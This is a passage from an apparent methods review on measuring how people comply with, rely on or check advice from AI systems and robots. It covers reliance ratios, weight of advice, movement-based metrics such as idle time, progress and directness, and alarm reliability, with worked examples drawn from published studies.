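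Evaluators have to read the two measures together, because someone who never switches scores 100% on relative self-reliance and zero on relative AI reliance, and someone who always switches scores the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A researcher who reported only one of these results would have called the examples a success or a failure, depending on which one it was.

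Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw an AI system's classification and could then change their own. One group also saw which words had influenced the system.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
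| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The researchers seem too generous in taking the 72% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. People who saw only the verdict switched in 30% of the cases where they should have and 28% of the cases where they should not have, so they rarely switched and hardly distinguished between the two. With highlighted words, the figures were 39% and 31%, which suggests a slight ability to tell the cases apart.

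The low rates of switching may also have been sensible, because the advice in the test was no better than chance. The system was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its verdicts would be wrong, which gave them enough cases to measure how participants responded to wrong advice. The results therefore cannot show how people would treat the same system in ordinary use.

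Each measure rested on only about four decisions per person, even with half the advice wrong, because each counts only decisions with a particular combination of first answer and advice. An expert who is nearly always right at first may provide no cases for relative AI reliance, which requires a wrong first answer.

Papers also use different denominators to calculate over-reliance. Suppose people start with a right answer and receive wrong advice in 10 cases, and follow the advice in 5 of them. In another 30 cases, they start with a wrong answer and receive correct advice. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, over-reliance is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the same 5 cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 12.5%.

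Asking people for a first answer before they see the advice takes time and may make them more reluctant to change their answer. In a fire, nobody can stop to state a preference before the robot points to an exit, so the evaluator has to compare groups with and without advice, or look for a change of course in records of movement.

### Weight of advice

When the advice is a number, people can follow it part of the way. Suppose a searcher estimates that 40 people are still in a building, the drone's estimate is 60, and the searcher settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.75. It is 0 if the searcher ignores the drone's estimate and 1 if the searcher adopts it. Raees and Papangelis print the formula with the numerator and denominator swapped, which would give 1.33 here, so it is safer to take the formula from another source.

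*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If the advisor's estimate is independent and about as accurate as one's own, moving halfway is usually best, so people tend to give advice too little weight. These figures are a useful benchmark for new results, but they depend on what people believed about the advisor, which may not have been true.

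The weight of advice does not measure whether the change improved the estimate. If there were 45 people in the building, the searcher who moved from 40 to 55 went from an error of 5 to an error of 10. The score is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 59, hears 60 and settles on 62 gets a weight of 3. Someone who starts at 60 has no score, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually cap the value at 1, but Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped it at 5 to see when people became more confident than the advice.

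The average weight people give to advice may not describe how any of them behaves. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it in full the other 30% has the same mean weight, 0.3, as someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice. An earlier study by Soll and Larrick found peaks in the distribution of weights at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of strategies. A histogram of the weights shows such a mixture.

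Love and colleagues also recommend plotting the change in each person's estimate against the distance between the advice and their first estimate. In their experiment, 89 people repeatedly judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with advice from a machine. Most commonly, people moved about the same proportion of the way toward the advice, however far away it was. Some gave distant advice more weight, as if they doubted themselves, and others gave it less, as if they doubted the machine.

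Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest scoring separately how often people change their answers after receiving advice and how much they change them when they do. They counted an answer as changed only if it moved by at least the width of the slider's knob, 3.5% of the scale. Between 34% and 54.5% of responses met this threshold, depending on the task. Labelling the same advice as coming from an AI system or from other people affected how often people changed their answers, but those who did change them used the advice in much the same way under either label. An average across all responses would not have separated these two findings.

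### Checking before deciding

Operators can also verify a recommendation before they accept or reject it, as the people guarding servers did when they looked for an intruder on camera. An operator who checks every recommendation and accepts the good ones may have the same compliance rate as one who accepts the same share without reading them. Only the first operator is exercising judgement, so a log should record separately whether the operator checked each recommendation and whether they accepted it.

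Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, scored decisions to accept or reject advice in a simulated search and rescue after a tornado in Houston. In four 12-minute missions each, 28 people, some with experience of operating drones, directed four or eight drones to find survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested two to four flight paths at a time. Good suggestions took a drone with supplies to survivors who needed them, while poor ones might take it through smoke or out of the search area. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes, without warning.

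Participants could open a suggestion to see its path and then accept or reject it. They could also accept or reject the whole set unread. If they accepted it, the system picked one suggestion at random. Meanwhile, they rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5. They could press a key whenever their trust changed, and a prompt reminded them 30 seconds after each rating.

Participants read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding and ignored about 4%. They rejected 96 sets without reading them and accepted only 23 that way. Hartzler and colleagues use "compliance" only for those 23 cases, which would put the compliance rate below 3%. This figure is not comparable with rates from other studies, because compliance ordinarily includes accepting a path after reading it.

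Unread acceptance was more common when people had recently reported high trust, which supports the idea that checking reflects distrust. However, the statistical test treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants also often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them, so some trust ratings may have been out of date.

After reading the suggestions, participants accepted good ones significantly more often than poor ones, but the difference in rejection rates fell just short of significance. Some rejections of good paths may have been justified. The system did not update a suggested path as the drone moved, so if the operator accepted late, the drone had to fly back to where it had been when the suggestion appeared. A path that was good when proposed could be poor a minute later, so evaluators should score it by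 its quality at the moment of decision.

Operators may have a high verification rate because they distrust the advice or because checking it is easy. Hartzler and colleagues think their participants checked so often because they were not very busy, and recommend harder tasks in which checking means neglecting something else. Operators may also open a suggestion without examining it. The best sign that checking is useful is that operators who check accept more good advice and less bad advice.

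Questionnaire answers are again only a rough guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, which fits the view that checking the evidence and trusting the system are partly alternatives.

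### Missed opportunities and misled answers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, applied scores like Schemmer and colleagues' to people who knew their subject and wanted to win. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, played 24 matches with the help of 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

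The researchers counted a missed opportunity when a team kept a wrong answer even though an AI teammate had given the right one, and a misled answer when a team replaced a right answer with a wrong suggestion. Teams missed 3.9% of 998 opportunities and were misled in 1.7% of 666 cases. These rates are best treated as approximate, because the two totals add up to more than the 1,440 decisions, and no decision should count toward both, since a first answer can't be both right and wrong.

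Both rates look very low, partly because the denominators include many easy cases. In 820 of the 998 opportunities, the team was unsure of its first answer or had none, so it had little to lose by accepting a suggestion. Teams missed only 1.1% of these, but they missed 16.9% of the other 178, where they were confident in a wrong answer. In 604 of the 666 cases where a team began with the right answer, at least one AI teammate agreed with it. The misled rate was 12.9% in the 62 cases where neither agreed, which are the ones that test a team's judgement.

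Agreement from an AI teammate could also do harm. In 31 cases, one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. These 31 cases account for about half of all missed opportunities.

The definition of a missed opportunity also leaves out some mistakes. A team that switched from one wrong answer to another did not count as missing an opportunity, because it had switched, even though the right answer was on the screen. With several advisors, an evaluator should count such cases separately.

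The tournaments also tested delegation, in which people decide whether to let an AI system act before they know what it will do. On other questions, an AI teammate could answer for the team, and a wrong answer shut the team out of that question. A team could prevent this by muting the AI teammate, but the muting lasted for the rest of the game. A team deciding whether to mute has no recommendation to accept or reject, so none of the scores above apply. Gor and colleagues instead compared each team's points with an estimate of what it would have earned with the AI teammate active, and with the most it could have earned by muting at the ideal time.

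Eight of the nine teams gained from muting their AI teammate, and they achieved 79% of the greatest possible gain. Only 9% of the muting decisions came at the ideal moment. 73% came too late, often after the AI teammate had already lost points, and 18% came too early, by almost 10 questions on average in a game of 20. These figures depend on estimates, because when an AI teammate answers early and wrongly, nobody can know whether a human player would have got the question right.

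## Measuring compliance from movement: idle time, distance moved and distance to the target

When a recommendation names a place, the operator's movements can show how fully and how quickly they followed it, without an evaluator interrupting them to ask. A searcher's handset, a remotely driven robot or a bus can log its position every second, and the evaluator can use the log to calculate idle time, distance moved and distance to the target.

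Idle time is the part of the observation window in which the operator's speed stays below a set threshold, such as 0.3 metres per second. Movement distance, *L*, is the length of the operator's path, calculated by adding the distances between successive positions. Distance to the recommended target, *d*, is how far the operator is from the place the advisor named. The evaluator needs it at the start of the window (*d*₀) and at the end (*d*₁).

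Two ratios combine these distances:

- progress = (*d*₀ − *d*₁) ÷ *d*₀
- directness = (*d*₀ − *d*₁) ÷ *L*

Progress is the share of the original distance to the target that the operator has closed. It is 100% if the operator has arrived, zero if they are no nearer, and negative if they are further away. Directness is the metres gained towards the target per metre travelled. It ranges from 1 for heading straight to the target to −1 for heading straight away from it.

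### Three searchers

Suppose a drone recommends a room 40 m away to three searchers, and the evaluator scores each of them over the next 20 seconds.

| | Searcher A | Searcher B | Searcher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time | 4 s | 2 s | 18 s |
| Movement distance | 32 m | 34 m | 3 m |
| Distance to the target at the end | 8 m | 38 m | 37 m |
| Progress | 80% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Directness | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
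| Speed while moving | 2.0 m/s | 1.9 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Likely interpretation | Following | Going elsewhere | Hesitating |

Idle time does not distinguish A from B, because both were moving for most of the window. An evaluator who treated low idle time as a sign of compliance would even rank B above A. Final distance does not distinguish B from C. They ended up 38 m and 37 m from the room, although B had jogged to another part of the building and C had barely moved. Distance moved is also not enough on its own, since A and B covered almost the same distance.

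Together, the three measures distinguish the searchers. A moved a long way and ended up near the target, B moved just as far but got no nearer to it, and C stood still. An accept-or-reject log would record both B and C as refusals, although B chose a different destination and C may still have been deciding.

The connection between the measures is easier to see if progress is broken into parts:

progress = directness × speed while moving × time spent moving ÷ *d*₀

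For A, this is 1.00 × 2.0 × 16 ÷ 40, or 80%. B's progress is low because directness is low, and C's is low because C spent only 2 seconds moving. A searcher carrying heavy equipment might follow the advice as faithfully as A but make little progress because of a slow pace.

Directness means little unless the operator has moved a reasonable distance. C gets the same perfect score as A after moving only 3 m, and someone who never moves has no score because the formula divides by zero. Progress is unreliable when the target is close, because one step towards a room 2 m away can close nearly half the distance.

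Some similarly named measures do not involve a recommended target. Chen, Giannoli and Floreano (2026), in *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View*, had 14 people steer a simulated swarm of 15 drones through a series of gates, using either body movements or a conventional transmitter. "Path directness" was the sum of the straight-line distances from gate to gate, divided by the length of the path flown. Body-motion control shortened the path by 7.0% and raised directness by 0.052. Everyone had to fly through the same gates, so these figures describe how well people steered.

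The difference matters for searcher B, who may have walked in a straight line. Someone who sets off at about 61° to the direction of the target and walks 34 m straight ends up 38 m from it. B would then score 1 on a measure that compares the path with a straight line between its two ends, but 0.06 on a measure of how much nearer the path brought B to the recommended room.

### The window, the threshold and the noise

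If the window is too short, the scores mostly reflect how fast people read. Suppose A and B stood still only at the beginning, and B then walked in a straight line. After 5 seconds, A would have covered 2 m and B nearly 6 m, and B would be slightly closer to the recommended room than A, even though B was heading somewhere else. A strict definition of success causes a similar problem. A needs 24 seconds to reach the room, including 4 seconds of reading and the walk at 2 m per second, so an evaluator who required arrival within 20 seconds would record A as refusing.

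The window should therefore be long enough for people to read the message and cover the distance at a normal pace, but not much longer, because people also reach places for their own reasons. If searchers have to check the whole floor, all of them will eventually visit the recommended room, and a long enough window would give a compliance rate of 100% with or without a drone. To see this, the evaluator can plot the share of people who have arrived against time, with one line for people who received the advice and one for people who did not. The gap between the lines is the effect of the advice, and it will usually widen and then close. The evaluator should choose the main window before looking at these lines, to avoid picking the moment when the gap is widest.

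The speed threshold has to be high enough that errors in the position log don't count as movement. Suppose the errors make successive readings differ by 5 cm even when nobody moves. With ten readings a second, a motionless person appears to travel at 0.5 m per second, which is above the 0.3 m per second threshold. Searcher C's idle time would fall from 18 seconds to zero. The errors would also add about 9 m to C's path, lowering directness from 1.00 to about 0.25. With one reading a second, the same errors look like a speed of 0.05 m per second and add less than 1 m. Evaluators can take readings less often or smooth them, although readings many seconds apart would miss someone who steps into a room and straight out again.

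A position log also doesn't show whether someone who is standing still is working or doing nothing. A searcher who stops to listen for a casualty, or shines a torch round a room from the doorway, is idle by this definition. If such work is common, the handset's motion sensor or a video recording can help separate it from waiting.

### Which distance to measure

In a building, the straight-line distance to a room can be misleading. Suppose the recommended room is 10 m away on the other side of a wall, and the only way in is to walk 15 m along the corridor, 10 m across and 15 m back. A searcher who has walked the first 15 m is following the advice, but their straight-line distance to the room has grown from 10 m to 18 m.

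| After walking 15 m | Straight-line distance | Walkable distance |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 m | 40 m |
| Now | 18 m | 25 m |
| Progress | −80% | 38% |
| Directness | −0.53 | 1.00 |

Walkable distance, the length of the shortest route a person could take, is the better measure wherever walls or obstacles matter. To calculate it, an evaluator needs a floor plan that shows which doors were open at the time. Straight-line distance is good enough for open ground and for most drones. When a warning system instructs a pilot to climb or descend, the equivalent measure is altitude.

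An evaluator who measures distance only at the end of the window can also miss people who arrive early and leave. A searcher might reach a room 10 m away, find it empty and move on, ending the window 12 m from it. Progress would be −20%, although the searcher followed the drone's recommendation. The evaluator should therefore also record the closest approach, which is the smallest distance to the target at any time in the window, and count anyone who reached the room as having arrived.

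### Targets that move or change

If the target moves, the operator's distance to it can shrink even if the operator stands still. Suppose the drone tells a searcher to join a colleague 40 m away, and the colleague walks 25 m towards the searcher. Measured progress is 63%, although the searcher hasn't moved. The evaluator can correct for this by counting only the operator's own steps. For each step, the evaluator calculates how much closer the operator would have come if the target had stayed where it was at that moment, then adds up the gains.

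Advisors also withdraw or replace their recommendations. If the drone withdraws its advice after 6 seconds because a colleague has just reached the room, a searcher who turns back is behaving sensibly. The measurement window should end when the advisor withdraws or replaces the recommendation, and an evaluator can exclude cases that ended too soon to judge. But excluding them can inflate the compliance rate if the advisor tends to withdraw advice when people are slow to act on it, because many of the excluded operators would then be hesitant ones.

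Compliance is also hard to measure when a system recommends visiting places in a set order, because one early detour can put every later visit out of sequence. *Optimal Assistance for Object-Rearrangement Tasks in Augmented Reality* (2020) addresses this problem in a study where people moved objects between locations with help from a system that knew the best order for the visits. The researchers counted departures from the best order, allowing for replanning after a departure, and divided by the number of possible departures.

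One measure of walking divided the shortest possible path through the places a person chose to visit, in the order they visited them, by the distance they actually travelled. Scoring this separately from departures from the recommended order keeps poor navigation from counting as refusal. Someone who ignored the recommended order but took the shortest route between stops would have many departures and an excellent path score.

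### When the advice is to stay put

An advisor may also tell people to wait, such as while a drone checks that a floor is safe. Idle time then indicates compliance rather than refusal. If the drone had told the three searchers to stay where they were, C would have followed the advice, but A and B would not have. Averaging idle time across both kinds of advice would therefore mix compliance with refusal.

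People also wait when they are confused or busy, so a baseline is essential, as *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) shows. Chicago's transit agency ran two pilots of software that recommended when buses should wait to avoid bunching. Supervisors saw each recommendation in an app, passed it on to the driver and confirmed in the app that they had done so. The researchers then checked what the bus did.

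In the first pilot, in October 2022, supervisors gave drivers adjusted departure times at a terminal. The researchers counted a departure as compliant if it was within 45 seconds of the instructed time, a limit they took from an earlier study. Of 80 departures, 28 (35%) were compliant. Drivers complied less often when the instructed time was further from the timetable, and those who did not comply tended to leave closer to the scheduled time.

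The researchers explain this partly by the agency's emphasis on punctuality. Drivers may have resisted large changes more than small ones, but the same pattern would appear if they had ignored the instructions completely. Under the 45-second test, a driver who always leaves on schedule will seem to comply with an instruction to leave 30 seconds early and to refuse one to leave 4 minutes early. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to apply the same test to comparable trips without instructions.

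The second pilot, in November 2023, included such a comparison. Supervisors met buses at three stops along another route and asked drivers to hold. The researchers estimated how long each stop should have taken, given the number of people getting on and off, and subtracted this from the time the bus stood there. They counted a hold as compliant if the extra time exceeded that of 90% of the trips without an instruction. By this measure, 99 of the 174 holds (56.9%) were compliant.

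The test is built so that 10% of the trips without an instruction would also have passed. The earlier formula for the effect of advice, (56.9 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), suggests that the instruction caused a long wait on about 52% of the trips that would not otherwise have had one. This is only an estimate, because the software chose which buses to hold and they may have differed from the others. The test also ignores how long the driver was supposed to wait, so a driver who waited one minute when asked for three could count as fully compliant.

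The researchers attribute the higher rate in the second pilot to the supervisors, who were at the stop to enforce the wait. That may be right, but the second pilot also used a different test, which was more lenient towards drivers who waited for part of the time. The researchers also mention that some of the stops were just before a traffic light, which may have tempted drivers to leave early to catch the green.

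### Other reasons for the same movements

People may stand still after a recommendation because they are reading it. A message of 20 words can take 5 seconds or more to read, a quarter of a 20-second window. If the handset logs when someone opens and closes the message, the evaluator can subtract the reading time or start the window afterwards. Eye tracking records reading more directly. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* proposes recording how long people follow the robot during an evacuation, as well as their head and eye movements, including whether they notice the exit signs.

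Standing still can also mean that someone is stuck. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved puzzles by sliding cars around a board and could press a button for help from an AI system. The researchers counted a person as idle when they were neither selecting nor moving a car. The typical pause before a request for help was longer than about 92% of the same person's other pauses in that puzzle. These people were idle because they wanted advice, so an idle searcher is not necessarily resisting it.

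The researchers also measured idle time after the AI system helped, stopping the clock at the next change to the puzzle, whether the person or the system made it. A quick second move by the system would therefore shorten the person's recorded idle time. To measure the operator's response, an evaluator should stop the clock only when the operator acts.

Operators sometimes don't follow advice because they haven't seen it. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes an advisor for people who supervise several search drones at once. In a preliminary experiment, the drones' alerts and the advisor's messages appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to deal with the alerts and often missed the advice. A log of the drones' movements would have made many of them seem to refuse advice they had not read. The researchers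 then put the alerts and advice in one list, with the advice in a different colour.

In movement data, confusion about the route can look like a decision to go elsewhere. Daniele (2023), in *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms*, tested computer-generated directions through unfamiliar buildings and measured how far participants were from the goal. Participants were trying to reach the goal, so a large distance was a sign of unclear directions. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) cites earlier work that recorded drivers on video and found that complicated routes, inaccurate maps and badly timed instructions were among the causes of departures from a satnav's route. It also notes that a record of a car's position may not show whether the driver had chosen a recommended route.

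A blocked route can produce almost the same figures as a refusal. Suppose a fourth searcher walks 17 m straight towards the recommended room, finds the corridor blocked by debris, and walks back. The searcher has then moved 34 m and is 40 m from the room, compared with 34 m and 38 m for B. Their closest approach distinguishes them, because the fourth searcher got within 23 m of the room, while B, assuming B walked in a straight line, never came closer than 35 m. Evaluators should also log which doors and corridors were impassable, and preferably exclude recommendations that nobody could have carried out.

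Fatigue reduces speed and increases idle time over a long mission. If the wrong recommendations come at the end of a test, tired searchers will respond slowly to them and may appear to have recognised the errors. Varying the order of right and wrong recommendations helps, as does comparing each person's speed after a recommendation with their speed shortly before it.

The opposite mistake is to credit the advice when the target was already on the operator's way. If A had been jogging towards the recommended room before the message came, the scores would be just as good. The evaluator can check for this by projecting the operator's earlier course forward. If that course would have ended 8 m from the room anyway, the operator has shown no response to the advice. Turning round to get there is a clear response. In a planned test, it is simpler to recommend rooms in a different direction from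 the operator's current heading.

A projection works badly near corners and junctions, where people turn without any advice, so a no-advice baseline is safer. For people who received no advice, the evaluator records which room the drone would have recommended and measures their average progress towards it. The evaluator then subtracts that figure from the average progress of people who did receive advice.

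### Divergence from a displayed route

When an advisor recommends a whole route, an evaluator can measure how closely people kept to it. *Human-Robot Collaborative Minimum Time Search through Sub-priors in Ant Colony Optimization* (Gil and Sanfeliu, 2024) uses the divergence distance, which is the average distance from each position recorded during the search to the nearest point on the displayed route.

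Twenty people each worked with a humanoid robot to find a small object, made of three board-game tiles, in an outdoor area of 21 by 27 m. A tablet showed a green path for the person and a red one for the robot. In the first search, the software planned both paths on its own. Before the second, participants drew rectangles around the areas they wanted to search, and the software took these into account.

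The average divergence was 0.65 m (SD 0.76 m) in the first search and 0.46 m (SD 0.26 m) in the second. Gil and Sanfeliu suggest that participants had become better at finding their own position on the tablet. Participants may also have followed the second path more closely because it suited them, as the share of the plan inside their preferred areas rose from 40% to 71%. Everyone did the two searches in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of practice and preference.

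The difference is also small compared with the variation between people and the likely measurement error. A third person, rather than the robot, marked the participant's position on the map by hand, and the marks may often have been wrong by a large part of a metre. In the first search, the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that most people stayed close to the path and a few strayed far from it. If so, the number of people who left the route is more informative than the average.

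Participants had instructions to follow the green path, so the divergence distance measures how accurately they followed it but is little evidence of whether they would have chosen to. It also doesn't depend on time or direction. Searcher C, who stayed near the start of the route, would have a divergence close to zero, like A, and so would someone who walked the route backwards. Evaluators who use this measure also need to report progress along the route.

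### Advising agents for teams of robots

Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017) ran the largest experiments with an advisor for people who control robots, reported in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*. They logged the robots' idle time and the area the robots covered, and counted how often operators took the advice. Their results show that these measures can differ widely.

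In the search task, one operator at a computer supervised ten small robots as they looked for green objects. Robots got stuck, lost their connection or stopped to have the operator check a possible find. The advisor recommended the action it estimated would speed up the search most, in text and through a headset, with messages such as "Robot 3 is stuck, try to get it loose". Forty-four people did the task twice, a week apart, once with the advisor and once without. They earned a small payment for each object but nothing for taking advice.

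| | Simulated office | Real office | Simulated yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Length of session | 40 min | 15 min | 40 min |
| Robots' idle time, without and with advice | 1,860 s → 1,540 s | 3,244 s → 2,720 s | 1,455 s → 1,053 s |
| Area covered | 462 m² → 529 m² | 305 m² → 462 m² | 845 m² → 1,144 m² |
| Objects found | 31.2 → 37.7 | 7.0 → 14.1 | 30.1 → 34.1 |

The idle times must be totals for all ten robots, because 15 minutes is only 900 seconds. In the real office, the robots were therefore idle for about 36% of their combined time without advice and 30% with it. In the simulated office, the figures were about 8% and 6%.

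These figures show that the advisor helped, but they do not measure compliance. A robot may stand idle because the operator is ignoring advice to free it or following advice to free a different one. With ten robots and one operator, even perfect compliance leaves some robots waiting. Idle time also depends on the quality of the advice. If the advisor sent the operator to unimportant tasks first, an operator who complied would leave more robots idle.

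Operators followed more than 95% of the advice. In their first report of the experiment, published under the same title in 2015, Rosenfeld and colleagues took this as a sign that operators had come to trust the advisor. The figure probably includes many actions that operators would have taken anyway, because much of the advice was about dealing with a robot that had got stuck or found something, and the robot also alerted the operator with a blinking icon and a recorded voice. The researchers could have estimated the overlap by running the advisor silently during the sessions without advice and counting how often operators did what it would have recommended.

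For their second task, in a simulated warehouse, the same researchers counted advice as accepted if the operator carried it out while it was on the screen. The observation window had no fixed length, because the advice disappeared when the operator completed it or when the software found something more urgent. An operator who was slow to carry out the advice could therefore count as having refused it.

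In the warehouse, ten robots brought shelves to packing stations, and the operator packed orders and dealt with obstacles and breakdowns. The researchers compared an advisor that considered only the next action with one that looked two actions ahead. Thirty computer science students used both advisors.

| | One action ahead | Two actions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of advice per session | 56.5 | 56.1 |
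| Advice accepted | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Orders packed, of 26 | 23.8 | 25.0 |

Students packed more orders with the advisor whose advice they followed less, so neither team performance nor compliance is a good proxy for the other. The two advisors reportedly gave the same advice about 80% of the time. If students accepted this shared advice equally often from both, the gap of 11 percentage points in overall compliance came entirely from the other 20%, where acceptance must have differed by about 55 points. An overall compliance rate can therefore hide a large difference in how people respond to a small share of recommendations.

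Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that people may not have understood the reasons for the more far-sighted advice. However, 30 students from other subjects accepted 98.6% of the two-action advisor's advice and 98.4% of the advice from one that looked three actions ahead. The researchers think these students may have relied on the advisor more because they were less technical, or because this version of the task was harder. Both differences were present at once, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

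In an earlier stage of the project, 30 students followed all of an advisor's advice but packed fewer than 8 orders on average, compared with more than 20 in the sessions without it. The advisor simply listed tasks in the order in which they came up. To find out how long each task took, the researchers paid the students for every piece of advice they followed as well as for every order they packed. The researchers attribute the poor performance to both the simple advisor and the payment.

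Evaluators can use movement to measure compliance with only some of this advice. If the advisor tells an operator to send a robot to a better position, evaluators can track the robot's distance to that position. They can't do this for advice to pack an order. Barr and colleagues' more recent advisor can recommend changing a drone's altitude or revising the estimated chance of finding someone in an area, and evaluators need a log of commands to measure compliance with either.

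### Idle time as a measure of teamwork

Most research on people who work beside robots uses idle time to measure fluency, or how smoothly the team works together, not whether people follow advice. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared two versions of a robot that shared a workspace with a person. One took the shortest path for each movement, and the other adapted its path to the person's movements. With the adaptive robot, people were idle for 2.96% less time and the robot for 17.3% less. The person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more, and they finished the task 5.57% faster.

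The robot in that experiment worked with people on a shared task, and the researchers were not testing whether people accepted recommendations. The lower idle time means that people and robot got in each other's way less. The average distance between person and robot was also 15.1% greater with the adaptive version, and people reported feeling safer. In a test of whether people follow a guide robot, the same increase might suggest that they were falling behind or had stopped following.

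A team's schedule can determine its idle time, regardless of who is on the team. *Coordinating Shared Tasks in Human-Robot Collaboration by Commands* compared several ways of dividing a task between a person and a robot. Idle times were longest when the two had to take strict turns, because each had to wait for the other. If operators are often idle after a recommendation, an evaluator should therefore check whether they were waiting for the robot to finish something.

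No experiment published by late 2026 appears to combine idle time, movement distance and distance to a recommended target in a single test of compliance. Idle time comes from research on teamwork, path length and directness from research on steering and navigation, and distance from the recommended route or place from research on search and route directions. The augmented-reality study comes closest to combining them. It recorded departures from the best order and the distance people travelled, but not idle time or distance to the next recommended location.

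Nobody has established which values of these measures separate following a recommendation from hesitating or going elsewhere. Before using the measures on a whole data set, an evaluator could ask two people to watch recordings of perhaps 100 recommendations and label each response by hand, as researchers have done for simulated rescues in the video game Minecraft. The cases on which they disagree show how well any rule for classifying responses could do. The evaluator can then choose cut-offs for progress towards the target, distance moved and idle time that reproduce the agreed labels, and test them on a second set of recordings.

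## How the advisor's mistakes change compliance

Operators tend to follow an advisor less after it makes mistakes, and sometimes they are right to. An evaluator should therefore work out what a sensible operator would do before treating a low compliance rate as a problem.

### When responding pays

Suppose a detector checks a building for gas 10,000 times, and there is a leak during 1% of those checks. The detector catches 95% of the leaks and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks without a leak.

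| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are true, because leaks are so rare that false alarms from a small share of the safe checks outnumber the true ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) call this percentage the positive predictive value in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, and stress that it depends on how common the hazard is. In a building where leaks are present 10% of the time, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be true. Compliance rates from two sites are therefore hard to compare unless the hazard is about equally common at both.

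Whether to respond also depends on the costs. Let a needless response cost 1 unit. If a missed leak costs 10, ignoring all 590 alarms costs 950 and responding to all of them costs 495, so responding pays. If a missed leak costs 4, ignoring them costs only 380, and responding does not pay. In general, where *p* is the share of alarms that are true, responding pays if:

*p* × cost of a missed hazard > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless response

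Responding breaks even here when a missed leak costs 5.2 times as much as a needless response, assuming that responding to a real leak costs nothing. If responding costs the same whether or not the leak is real, the break-even ratio rises to 6.2.

An operator who knows only that the alarm has sounded should respond either every time or never, rather than respond to 16% of alarms because 16% are true. Checking each alarm may be better than both. If a handheld meter could show whether an alarm was true for a fifth of the cost of a needless response, checking all 590 alarms would cost as much as 118 needless responses, which is less than ignoring them all or responding to them all would cost at either price.

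### False alarms and misses

In Meyer's terms, false alarms give operators a reason to comply less with an alarm, and misses give them a reason to rely less on its silence. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested whether compliance and reliance change separately. In two experiments, one with 32 participants and one with 24, people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with help from an imperfect alarm. False alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. The researchers concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

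Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) were less sure in another report from the same year, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which became a journal article in 2007. They wrote that false alarms in the drone experiments had seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, but that their measures had been too weak to show this clearly, so they ran a more sensitive test.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid. Each of the other groups heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials.

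| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were correct | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| True alarms followed | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms followed | – | 35% | – |
| Time to respond to a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

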